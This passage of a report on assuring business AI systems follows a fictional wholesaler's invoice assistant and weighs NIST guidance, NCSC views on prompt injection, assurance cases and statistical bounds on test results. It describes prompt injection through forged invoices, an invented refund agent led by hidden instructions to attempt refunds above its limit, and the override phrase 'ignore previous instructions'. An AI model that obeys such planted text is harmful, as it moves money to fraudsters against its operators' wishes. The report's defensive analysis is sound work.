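Even for ordinary software, these records are less reliable than they sound. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a one-day discussion in July 2025 among 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants said that different tools produce different component lists for the same software. They also said that some vendors handed over partial lists, or said they used open-source software without saying which, and argued that the government did not directly require more. One participant asked vendors for the source code to produce the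 list independently.

Summit participants also objected to attestation, because a supplier can follow good practices and still ship insecure software. Since 2023, chief executives have used a US government form to attest to practices drawn from NIST's framework. An executive order in 2025 would have replaced this with machine-readable records of how a supplier built its software, but a later order withdrew the requirement, and the form was still in effect at the time of the summit.

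### What the generative-AI profile adds

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a supplement for AI that NIST published in July 2024 as SP 800-218A. It is written for the companies that train models, the companies that build systems on them and the organisations that buy those systems. In the wholesaler's case, these are the laboratory, the software firm and the wholesaler itself. The supplement keeps the practices of the general framework and adds recommendations for AI. For example, secure storage should cover the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine what the model does) as well as the source code.

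The reasons for the additions are specific to AI. Training data may come from unknown sources, and an attacker who can alter the weights can alter the model's behaviour. Some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Booth and colleagues describe AI development as "still much more of an art than an exact science".

Secure development practices cannot cover a whole model. Engineers can track every version of the code that defines a model's architecture, but the weights exist only after training, and it is hard to trace everything that went into them. Organisations should therefore document the parts of the model that the practices do not cover. A buyer should ask for that document, because a supplier that claims full coverage has probably not checked carefully.

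The supplement also suggests that the buyer, system builder and model builder agree on who is responsible for each practice and how that party will attest to it. This would help the wholesaler, because the software firm cannot vouch for how the laboratory trained the model.

For the wholesaler, two limits on the supplement's scope matter more than its contents. It covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't address an assistant that misreads an invoice when no one has attacked it. It also covers only development and integration, not deployment or operation. A software firm could follow every recommendation and still have no evidence to show the finance director how the assistant will perform in her accounts department.

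### What carries over

The NCSC advises that the fundamentals of cyber security still apply to machine learning. The accounts assistant, for example, logs in to a mailbox and a ledger, and anyone who steals its password can do whatever it can do, whichever model it uses. The wholesaler therefore needs the same evidence about the assistant's accounts and permissions as it would for any other program.

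Checks on suppliers also apply to the assistant, because it contains ordinary libraries with ordinary flaws. If the software firm used an AI tool to write some of the code, the wholesaler should expect the same checks on that code as on the rest. Booth and colleagues say developers should examine all code before using it, whether or not AI wrote it. Participants at the S3C2 summit described a newer risk. Models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and attackers can publish malicious packages under those names. A component list and a check on each component's origin would help catch these packages too.

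Logging needs to cover more than it used to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. Attackers usually need several attempts before an injection works, so a run of failed requests to the payment service may be an early warning.

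An incident plan for an AI system is almost the same as one for secure software. If a payment goes to a fraudster, somebody must switch off the assistant, call the bank and find out which other payments are affected. The wholesaler can rehearse these steps before launch, and the record of the rehearsal is good evidence whatever caused the payment.

### What does not carry over

Testing ordinary software starts from a specification. For example, the payment service must reject any draft whose supplier and invoice number match a payment already made. A tester can derive cases from this rule and tell whether each result is right. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for "prepare the payment that this invoice calls for", because invoices arrive with handwritten corrections, unexplained discounts and references to phone calls. An experienced clerk may know, though nobody has written it down,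 that one supplier always bills for freight twice and sends a credit note a week later. In practice, testers replace the specification with a collection of past invoices and their correct payments, so the quality of that collection limits the quality of the test.

The two kinds of evidence differ in degree. Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that specifications for ordinary software are usually incomplete too. She retells a case from the 1980s in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor had instructions to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the term to mean the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

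Code review also finds less in an AI system. The software firm's own code mostly passes messages between the mailbox, the model and the ledger. A reviewer could read every line without learning whether the assistant reads "1.250" on a German invoice as 1,250 or 1.25. That depends on the model's weights, which depend on the training data. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem too. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. According to Shaw's summary of the company's first analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its code in February and released only data that night. CrowdStrike could find the flaw within hours and send out a corrected file, but a model that misreads German number formats may have no single faulty entry to find.

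A deeper difference, which makes prompt injection possible, is that language models don't separate instructions from data. Programmers can enforce that separation to prevent SQL injection, an almost 30-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database executes it. They use parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never executes the text. A language model receives the software firm's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For this reason, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that buyers should beware of products that claim to "stop" it.

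He prefers to think of the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and to limit what a confused deputy can do. He recommends, for example, that a model reading material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A supplier may send the wholesaler an invoice but may not edit the wholesaler's list of approved bank accounts, so under this rule the assistant may not edit the list while it is reading suppliers' e-mails. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

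Repeated tests also matter more for an AI system than for conventional software. A conventional program that handles an invoice correctly once will normally do so again if nothing else has changed. A language model usually chooses each token with some randomness, so the same invoice can lead to different drafts. If the assistant gets a particular invoice wrong one time in 20, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The software firm can reduce the randomness, but that does not guarantee the same answer when the supplier moves its logo or adds a line to the address.

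Repairs are also harder to verify. An engineer who fixes a bug in the payment service can point to the changed line, explain why the old one failed and run the case again. If the assistant accepts forged change-of-bank e-mails, the firm can retrain the model on more forgeries or reword its instructions. The assistant may then accept fewer, but nobody can point to what was fixed, and a retrained model may have become worse at something else. Filtering out known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does not show that the weakness is gone either, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the attack. Useful evidence after such a repair is the failure rate on new forgeries, together with the results of rerunning the old tests.

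Finally, the assistant can change while the wholesaler's and the software firm's code stay the same. If the laboratory hosts the model and updates it overnight, the component list may still show the same product name. The firm can verify a file on its own servers by comparing its digital fingerprint with the published one, but it cannot do this for a model that it reaches over the internet. Shaw describes a similar problem in a semiconductor plant, where a developer changed measurements he considered internal and discovered that other teams depended on them. Even correcting a bug could cause trouble if those teams had been compensating for it. Similarly, the software firm may have written its prompts to compensate for an old model that dropped the last digit of order numbers, and an improved model could then produce wrong numbers. Participants at the S3C2 summit mentioned delaying suppliers'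 updates by a day to several weeks so that others would run into the faults first. With a model, the wholesaler would also need to use the delay to repeat its own tests.

### The view that AI systems are still software

Some participants at the S3C2 summit thought the differences received too much attention. They said that systems built on language models are still software, that people can report their flaws through existing vulnerability catalogues, and that anyone who analyses them only as AI is "missing the bulk of the problem". They also worried that data scientists, who develop many of these systems, may have no security training.

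This is a good argument about where to begin. An attacker who wants the wholesaler's money may find it easier to steal an administrator's password than to write an invoice that fools the model, and a team that spends its whole budget red teaming the prompts may leave the password unprotected. But the claim about "the bulk of the problem" is the judgement of a few people in a small, invited group, reported without names, a count of who agreed, or any measurement of what share of incidents known practice would have prevented.

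The claim also concerns only security, and the wholesaler could lose more to misread amounts than to fraud. Even within security, experience with older attacks can mislead. David C wrote his article because he had noticed that many web security experts assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection, and so expected a remedy that does not exist.

The summit's discussion of component lists shows that the existing tools are not enough for AI. Participants wanted such lists, partly because a list of what went into a model might reveal poisoned training data. But suppliers were all compiling them differently, and Hamer and colleagues report that participants were unsure what the minimum fields should be. Some lists include the model and its data, but participants thought the system's operation needed consideration too. For the accounts assistant, a useful list would give the exact model version,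 the source of any data used to adapt it, the prompts and the tools it can call. Participants complained that the data behind current models is not public, so it is doubtful that the laboratory would disclose its training data.

### The statistical objection

Shaw argues that traditional engineering builds confidence through rigorous reasoning, domain knowledge and expert judgement, whereas a language model produces predictions that are probably approximately correct. Any assurance about the model's results can therefore only be probabilistic, and probabilistic assurance cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs.

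She draws on the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model, a standard picture of how to develop a system. Down the left side of the V, engineers turn the system's requirements into increasingly precise requirements for its parts, checking each step. Up the right side, they test the parts, put them together and check each stage against the corresponding requirements. Several companies can work this way because each can rely on the others' parts to meet their specifications. The software firm can't rely on a learned component in the same way. The laboratory can tell the firm that its model reads 99 per cent of amounts correctly on some test, but it can't guarantee that the model will read any particular amount correctly.

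Koopman's subject is physical systems such as self-driving cars, where a rare error can kill someone. The wholesaler's clerks also make mistakes, and the company has never required proof that they won't. Shaw doesn't conclude that organisations should avoid AI. She says most ordinary software isn't proven correct either, and often needn't be, because tolerating or repairing a failure can be cheaper than preventing it. The necessary confidence rises with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, since automation makes a person less likely to notice a problem in time. By this reasoning, an assistant that drafts payments for a clerk needs less evidence than one that sends them.

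The objection also applies more to the model than to the whole system, because a hard assurance is still possible for limits that ordinary code enforces, such as the payment service's list of approved accounts.

Shaw proposes keeping such different kinds of evidence together by recording each as a "credential" with four fields: the property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. Here are some credentials for the accounts assistant, with invented figures.

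| Property | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a wrong payee or amount | At most 5 in 1,000 | With 95 per cent confidence | Requirement set by the finance director |
| Drafts with a wrong payee or amount | 3 in 2,000 | High for invoices like last year's | Test of version 3.2 |
| Payments to accounts not on the list | None possible | High | Code review and attempted payments |
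| Wrong drafts that the clerk catches | Nearly all | Low | Opinion of the accounts manager |

The credibility field in the last row shows that nobody had measured the human review. A report that only mentioned "human review" would hide this. The format doesn't include a way to combine the rows into a decision. Shaw would like a "field guide" for that, which would compare methods of assurance by cost, coverage and rigour, but she presents it as an open problem. She illustrates her argument with cases and did not test whether credentials lead to better decisions.

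### Process evidence in place of benchmarks

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the research group Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, goes further, arguing that benchmarks cannot measure how secure an AI system is. A week later, the security expert Bruce Schneier brought the argument to a wider audience by reprinting the report's summary in *On AI Security* (2026), with the comment "Good report".

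According to BIML, once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in training data and inflate the scores. BIML also says that benchmarks measure narrow performance, and cites UC Berkeley research that found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing any tasks. Finally, it argues that security is a property of the whole system, so a model that does well on security tasks is not necessarily secure. Fortune (2026) reported the same concern from BIML's co-founder, Gary McGraw. For example, a model could be excellent at finding flaws in other people's code and still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

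BIML's alternative comes from the history of software security. Companies began by attacking finished products from outside, moved on to analysing code and designs, and eventually assessed how developers work. BIML thinks AI security is now roughly where software security was in 1998 and that a similar development will "probably" work. Meanwhile, it thinks organisations should manage risk through good assurance processes. A buyer could therefore ask the supplier for evidence about its process, including who analyses the threats, who reviews changes to the prompts, and what happens after a failed test.

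Part of this history may not repeat itself. Analysts could read the code of conventional software, but with a model they would have to read the weights, and Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. Design analysis transfers better, because the wholesaler can still draw a diagram of which component has access to what.

The clean-kitchen objection is also stronger for AI. A supplier of ordinary software can connect a practice to its result, since a second reviewer who spots a missing check removes a particular flaw. The link is looser for AI because, as David C notes, techniques such as marking outside text as data can make a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in an e-mail but can't rule it out. A record that the supplier used such techniques therefore doesn't show how often an attack would still succeed. Participants at the S3C2 summit recalled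 earlier meetings with industry where people said that producing component lists had become a box to tick. Process evidence for AI could easily become one too. BIML doesn't claim that such evidence would be conclusive, and warns that even good processes will not provide a way to measure security.

Others would rather repair the tests. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on autonomous agents in computer security, identifies three classes of weakness in current benchmarks and proposes countermeasures. It recommends treating a benchmark with the same suspicion as any other source of security claims. Some of the problem does not arise for the wholesaler. Its old invoices are not on the internet, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and a count of wrong amounts measures how well the assistant does its job. BIML's criticism is strongest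 against a supplier that offers a public benchmark score as proof of security, and much weaker against a private test of accuracy.

The wholesaler has reason to ask the software firm for both its test results and a record showing that it has repeated the test after every change of model. A good result describes one version on one day. The record is worth little without the results, but it gives the wholesaler reason to expect that the firm will test the next version too.

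The table sets the questions that secure-development evidence can answer beside those that remain when the product is an AI system.

| Question that secure-development evidence answers | Question that it leaves open for AI |
|---|---|
| Which components does the assistant contain, and where did they come from? | What did the model learn from its training data, and is it still the model that the wholesaler tested? |
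| Has a second engineer reviewed the code? | Does the model read this company's invoices correctly? |
| Do the components have known vulnerabilities? | Can text in an invoice or e-mail change what the assistant does? |
| Did the software pass each test case? | How often would it fail the same case if testers repeated it? |
| Has the supplier fixed the reported flaw? | How often does the fault still occur, and what else did the repair change? |
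| Do the logs show what the assistant did? | Was it the right thing to do? |
| Did the supplier follow its development process? | Is the resulting assistant good enough for this work? |

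## Researchers' proposals for a minimum set of properties

A buyer still has to decide whether a component list, a supplier's attestation and test results justify putting the system into production. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise that decision.

Such proposals are older than today's AI systems. In 2017, Breck and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*, a rubric for judging whether a machine-learning system is ready for production. Srivastava cites it as an example of long-standing practice. It predates assistants that read e-mail and call payment services, so it does not cover attacks in which text in an invoice redirects a payment. Newer proposals cover such attacks and give more detail on how test results should lead to a decision, but most have not yet been implemented.

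### An assurance case for the accounts assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to its supporting evidence and assumptions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such cases for the US Department of Defense. The top claim for every AI system is that, within its defined scope, it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The developer must assess the risks but can choose the method.

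Kapusta and colleagues want one argument for the whole system because specialists working separately can each approve a system that is unsafe. In their example, security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software and a safety board checks its mechanics, but neither considers whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. At the wholesaler, the IT department might check who can log in to the assistant and the accounts manager might check the amounts, without anyone testing the assistant with a forged invoice.

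This short case for the accounts assistant uses invented evidence. Its main claim is that no payment the assistant drafts will reach a fraudster's account, which follows if all three claims in the table are true.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service pays only accounts on the approved list | Two engineers reviewed the code; testers tried 50 payments to other accounts and the service rejected them all | Every payment goes through this service |
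| The assistant cannot change the list | Its credentials only allow it to read the list; testers tried to make it edit the list and failed | It cannot use a clerk's credentials |
| Every account on the list belongs to a genuine supplier | Staff phone the supplier before they change an account | The phone number does not come from the e-mail that asks for the change |

Suppose the team leaves out the last assumption. A clerk receives a forged e-mail requesting a change to a supplier's bank details and asks the assistant for the supplier's phone number. The assistant finds one in the e-mail's signature. The clerk calls it, the fraudster confirms the new account, and the clerk adds it to the list. The assistant then drafts the next payment to that account, and the payment service accepts it. The main claim is now false, even though the code review and test results are still correct and the clerk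 followed the procedure.

If the team had written the assumption down, a reviewer could have asked where clerks get the phone numbers, and the wholesaler could have told clerks to use only the number in the supplier's contract. An assurance case makes assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't reveal the ones everybody missed.

### What counts as proof

The evidence in the table varies in strength. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, offers a way to label it. The framework covers engineering work in which AI takes part, and divides that work into small units, each with its own requirement, rule for accepting the result and, where needed, a fallback. Each condition that the acceptance rule depends on needs one of four kinds of evidence:

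- a mathematical proof;
- data, with its statistical uncertainty;
- a recorded decision by a person or body with the authority to make it;
- an engineering assumption backed by reviews, tests or a track record.

Only a proof "discharges" the obligation. The other kinds can satisfy it, but the record has to show which kind was used. By this standard, the wholesaler has proved nothing in its assurance case. The code review and the rejected payments are engineering evidence, and the rule about phoning suppliers is a management decision. Tan points out that a person's authority to accept a result doesn't make the result correct, and the labels are useful because they prevent readers from mistaking a manager's signature for a measurement.

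Tan also distinguishes whether a check works from whether it checks the right thing. The payment service may verify without error that an account is on the approved list, but this doesn't show that the wholesaler owes the money.

Both points came up when Tan applied the framework to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI model wrote the program that defined the part's geometry, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The stress in one component, the flange, was 246.5 megapascals, about half the 469 the material allows.

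The flange's stress result changed by 25.9 per cent when the software divided the part into a finer grid. Tan had decided beforehand to count a result only if it changed by at most 5 per cent, so the flange did not get a pass and the question was left to an engineer's judgement. The rule allowed for a misleading peak at the end where the part is clamped, but the peak appeared at the other end, where the load is applied. Tan recorded this as a limitation and left the rule unchanged.

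The framework's own author carried out this single run and does not claim that the wing part is safe or that the AI model is reliable. The run does show that a criterion fixed in advance can hold back approval even when the main result looks excellent. It also shows that complete paperwork guarantees little, since all 17 units had their evidence in order before the run and three still ended with an open question for an engineer.

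### From test results to a decision

Cuneo and colleagues list what a requirement must state, from the claim to the treatment of uncertainty, and describe where requirements should come from. A team starts with an objective, a legal duty or a risk. It then specifies what someone must demonstrate before release, what the system must enforce in use, and what records the system must keep. Finally, the team rates what the organisation has for each task as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated.

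They apply this to a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain customers' bills and arrange payments that the customer approves. The bank's payment service is sufficient for its existing uses, but nobody has shown that it works safely with the assistant, and the bank has no tests for the assistant. The bank therefore approves engineering and evaluation, but not deployment.

Some of the criteria require the assistant to resolve customers' requests at least as well as the bank's existing service, with fewer interactions and at no greater total cost per resolved request, including failed attempts and corrections. Others concern particular failures. If somebody changes the payee after the customer has approved a payment, the bank's system must reject the payment. If the connection fails after a payment has gone through, the system must check whether the payment went through instead of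 paying again. The wholesaler could adopt both of these tests unchanged.

Srivastava focuses on the step from results to approval, and proposes keeping three separate records. The first contains the test results. The second marks each claim as supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The third contains the decision. Keeping them apart makes it harder to approve a system because of a good test result without asking what that result supports.

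In an invented example, instructions hidden in a note led a refund agent to attempt a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. Testers then forced 25 such attempts, and none of the refunds went through. The company had decided to tolerate a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, and 25 attempts without a failure are too few to rule out a higher rate. The claim that the safeguards work is therefore unresolved.

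The company adds a separate check on its server, and an independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts. Again no refund goes through, which is enough to support the claim at the 10 per cent limit. The agent still can't go into full use, because the company has banned unauthorised refunds altogether and has no evidence from realistic operation that the ban holds. The company approves a 30-day pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests, with the new check in place.

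Eight rules govern such approvals. For example, a system can't be fully deployed while a claim connected to a severe or irreversible harm remains unresolved. Where such harm is possible, some of the evidence must come from people who didn't build the system, and the person who approves it can't be its evaluator or the owner of the business case. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

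### Floors that a good average cannot offset

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document, called a profile, for each agent that a bank uses. The paper is a working draft from a group that includes a former head of a US banking regulator and staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that sponsors the project. Each profile makes the single claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated job, with stated permitted and forbidden actions, and under stated controls.

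A profile contains floors, which are conditions that the agent either passes or fails. If it fails one, the bank can't issue the profile, however well the agent performs on average. For example, an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime must never attempt a forbidden regulatory filing or customer contact, or invent a fact in a report. For the accounts assistant, a floor could be that no forged e-mail in the test leads to a draft payment.

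The floors are less demanding than they first appear, because Hsu and colleagues require them but do not always set their values. For example, the crime-alert agent must recognise cases outside its job at a rate above "the mandatory threshold", but they give no number, so the bank or someone else has to choose one.

The same refusal to average applies to the quality of the evidence. A claim is at level 1 if the bank has only compiled its own documents, at level 2 if it has run tests, and at level 3 if a qualified outsider has run them. Each of the four parts of the claim gets a level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest:

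*L* = min(*L*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *L*<sub>job</sub>, *L*<sub>actions</sub>, *L*<sub>controls</sub>).

If outsiders had tested the accounts assistant's permissions but the wholesaler had only written documents about everything else, the profile would be at level 1. An average would hide the fact that only the permissions had been tested.

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how people behave as well as on its settings. If a person must approve every important action but the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They propose slipping harmless but incorrect drafts into the queue, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Srivastava similarly gives no credit for human review until somebody has measured it with planted errors. At the wholesaler, a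 measured catch rate would replace the accounts manager's opinion that the clerk catches nearly everything.

A profile also lists the changes that void it, such as a new model that could behave differently, a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important control. In one example, a bank's agent investigates payments that have gone wrong. It can read records, write drafts and add internal notes, but it can't move money or write to customers. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it repeats the tests. This is stricter than ETSI's standard, which only recommends a retest.

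Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. Hsu and colleagues allow partial retests but don't specify which changes need them. Srivastava suggests a default rule in which each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on. The size of a change and the importance of the component then determine what happens to the evidence. For the refund agent, a small correction to the prompt leaves all the evidence valid, while a major change of model invalidates the evidence on excessive refunds. The rule does not yet cover accumulated small changes, so a team could rewrite a prompt one sentence at a time without ever triggering a test.

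### Assessment by outsiders

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide materials for an assessor from outside the team that builds and runs the system. The materials are a chart of who is responsible for what, questions for each group of people involved, a rubric for rating both the process and its results against best practice, and a report template. The researchers borrow the idea of assurance from accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and an assurance engagement also examines how the company produces them.

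The researchers tried the materials on two real systems: one that labels documents in a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

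This is more testing on real systems than the other proposals have had, but it leaves many questions unanswered. The research team carried out both pilots itself, so the evidence that others could use the method comes mainly from the interviews. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one-off assessments might find similar problems. They also do not try to show that a better process causes better results, which matters to a buyer who sees only a high rating for the process.

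### How far the proposals overlap

The table compares the four most detailed proposals for what an organisation should demonstrate about a system. "Yes" means the proposal calls for evidence of the property, at least where it is relevant.

| Property of the system | Cuneo and colleagues | Srivastava | Hsu and colleagues | Tan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its task to a stated criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
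| Has a planned response to failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Leaves a record of what the AI did | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Keeps to a written list of permitted and forbidden actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Withstands hostile input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Has human reviewers who measurably catch errors | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Treats different groups of people fairly | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
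| Costs no more than the alternative | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |

Three of the eight properties appear in all four proposals, and two more appear in every proposal except Tan's, which deals with engineering documents and calculations instead of agents that act. The gaps exist partly because the proposals differ in scope. Hsu and colleagues, for example, leave fairness to other frameworks. No proposal sets a numerical level that every system must reach.

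The overlap is weaker evidence of a consensus than the totals suggest. The three proposals that deal with agents all draw on NIST publications, so they might agree because they started from the same list. The proposals also leave out whether reviewers catch errors. Cuneo and colleagues tie each approval to the exact payee and amount, which prevents anyone from altering a payment after it is approved, but a customer or clerk could still approve a wrong payment without reading it.

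### One floor for all systems, or requirements for each use

The proposals differ on how much a common standard can fix in advance. A common minimum would make systems easier to compare and would help organisations that can't design their own assessment, of which Kim and colleagues say there are many. It would also protect outsiders. According to Hsu and colleagues, everyone who relies on a bank's agent currently depends on the bank's own judgement and description of it. The wholesaler's suppliers are in the same position. A minimum set by someone else is also harder to waive under pressure, because a finance director can relax her own criterion before a launch but not one that her bank or insurer imposes.

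By contrast, Cuneo and colleagues reject a universal set of tests even for systems with the same level of independence, because what needs testing depends on what the system can do and what authority it has. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly assumes no universal performance threshold or common level of acceptable risk for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, though it grades them from T0 to T5 by the strength of the evidence.

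Robots also show how hard it is to write a rule that suits every system. A rule that the system must stop when something goes wrong could make some systems less safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The accounts assistant could also cause trouble if it stopped after the bank had accepted a payment but before the ledger recorded it, because someone might then pay the invoice again.

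Supporters of a common floor could reply that the rule only needs rewording, so that it requires the system to reach a safe state that its developer has defined and tested. Aviation already has wording this general. Tan mentions three "overarching properties" for products that need approval (intent, correctness and innocuity), which came out of an initiative sponsored by the US aviation regulator. Such general words can apply to almost anything, but someone has to decide what they mean for an assistant that drafts payments. If the developer decides, the common floor loses most of the protection it offered.

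An organisation that sets its own requirements for each use may choose lenient ones. The proposals include procedural safeguards against this, such as fixing the threshold before the test, using independent testers and making exceptions expire. These safeguards make a lenient choice visible but don't prevent it. Srivastava says that the refund agent's 10 per cent limit suits only a restricted pilot and that a general release would need a far lower limit, but none of the eight rules specifies that lower limit. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that banks and vendors have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and that only pilots can show whether the countermeasures are sufficient.

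A common minimum standard can also be lenient. If regulators set it low enough for every payment assistant on the market to pass, the wholesaler would learn almost nothing from a pass, and software firms might treat the standard as a target.

The two positions are easier to reconcile on limits to a system's actions than on a maximum error rate. A shared maximum would need a shared test, but a limit on actions depends much less on which test is used. The rule "The payment service must reject accounts that are not on the approved list" means the same at every wholesaler, and testers can check it in an afternoon. A minimum standard for a narrow class of systems could therefore begin with a few such limits and a duty to measure and publish error rates, and let each organisation decide what rate is acceptable. This would be enforceable, though it would not satisfy those who want a guaranteed level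 of quality.

### Whether the proposals predict failures

None of these proposals includes evidence that systems meeting it fail less often in production. Cuneo and colleagues and Srivastava worked through invented examples, Tan completed one run, and Kim and colleagues say that they need larger and longer studies. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question which measures best predict real incidents. They plan to test first whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

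Srivastava outlines a way to test whether the proposed method helps reviewers find gaps, one of seven hypotheses that nobody has yet tested. Some reviewers would reconstruct documented incidents with the method and others without a structured method, and researchers would compare how often each group found the gap that investigators later reported. A fair study would have to hide the outcome from the reviewers, because weaknesses are easy to spot once they know about the loss.

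It would also need to include systems that went on to work well, because a method that rejected every system would never miss a failure but would be useless to the wholesaler. Another of the hypotheses is that the rules block approvals experts consider unsupported without also blocking many that experts would accept. Cuneo and colleagues suggest comparing their method with established practice on matched cases, and counting a justified refusal to deploy as a useful result.

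## What a given number of tests can establish

In Srivastava's refund agent example, 25 forced attempts without a failure were too few to show that the failure rate was at most 10 per cent, but 60 more were enough. A short calculation explains both results, and the finance director can apply it to any supplier's test report.

### The bound for a test without failures

Say the assistant prepares a wrong draft with probability *p* on each invoice, and each result is independent of the others. One invoice goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* invoices in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a long clean run would be. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

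(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of AI models. For the refund agent, 25 clean attempts give a limit of 11.3 per cent and 60 give 4.9 per cent.

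The "95 per cent" describes the test, not the assistant. About 5 per cent of assistants that get one invoice in 100 wrong would still handle 300 without a mistake and pass. A perfect assistant would pass too. When a test finds no failures, the lower limit of the usual exact interval for the error rate (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

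### What "passed 300 tests" permits

The wholesaler handles 10,000 invoices a month, or about 500 per working day. If the software firm has 20 customers of that size, its assistant handles 10,000 invoices a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong drafts a day this allows, in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

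A system that passed 300 tests could therefore still produce 99 wrong drafts a day across all customers, about five of them at the wholesaler. The last column is volume multiplied by failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same formula and repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure, from strict to broad, because the definition changes the count. The wholesaler would have to decide, for instance, whether a draft with the right amount but the wrong due date is a failure.

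To claim a rate below one in 1,000, the firm needs 2,995 clean trials. If it wants to allow one failure, it needs about 4,740, because the chance of seeing at most one failure must also fall to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05, with *p* = 0.001.

The longer test can be worth the trouble because it is less likely to reject a good system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calls the risk of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. An assistant that errs on one invoice in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted error rate, has a 74 per cent chance of passing the shorter test and a 92 per cent chance of passing the longer one.

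The firm has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans 2,995 trials but would extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, an assistant that fails once in 1,000 trials has about an 8 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how to report a test with no failures. The system it tests turns plain-language descriptions into a formal language for engineering models and keeps correcting its output until it conforms to the language's rules. All 604 cases succeeded. The paper gives an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on the failure rate for cases like those tested, and states that the result does not extend to arbitrary inputs. That limit may be too low, because each case paired a prompt with one of four models, and if every prompt went to all four, there were only 151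 different prompts.

Tests that find no harmful answers are better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with a given rate of harmful answers and the other with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, 458 harmless answers shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 10. If it is 0.1 per cent, 520 harmless answers shift them by a factor of only about 1.3. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests against this standard and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

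### Repeated runs of the same documents

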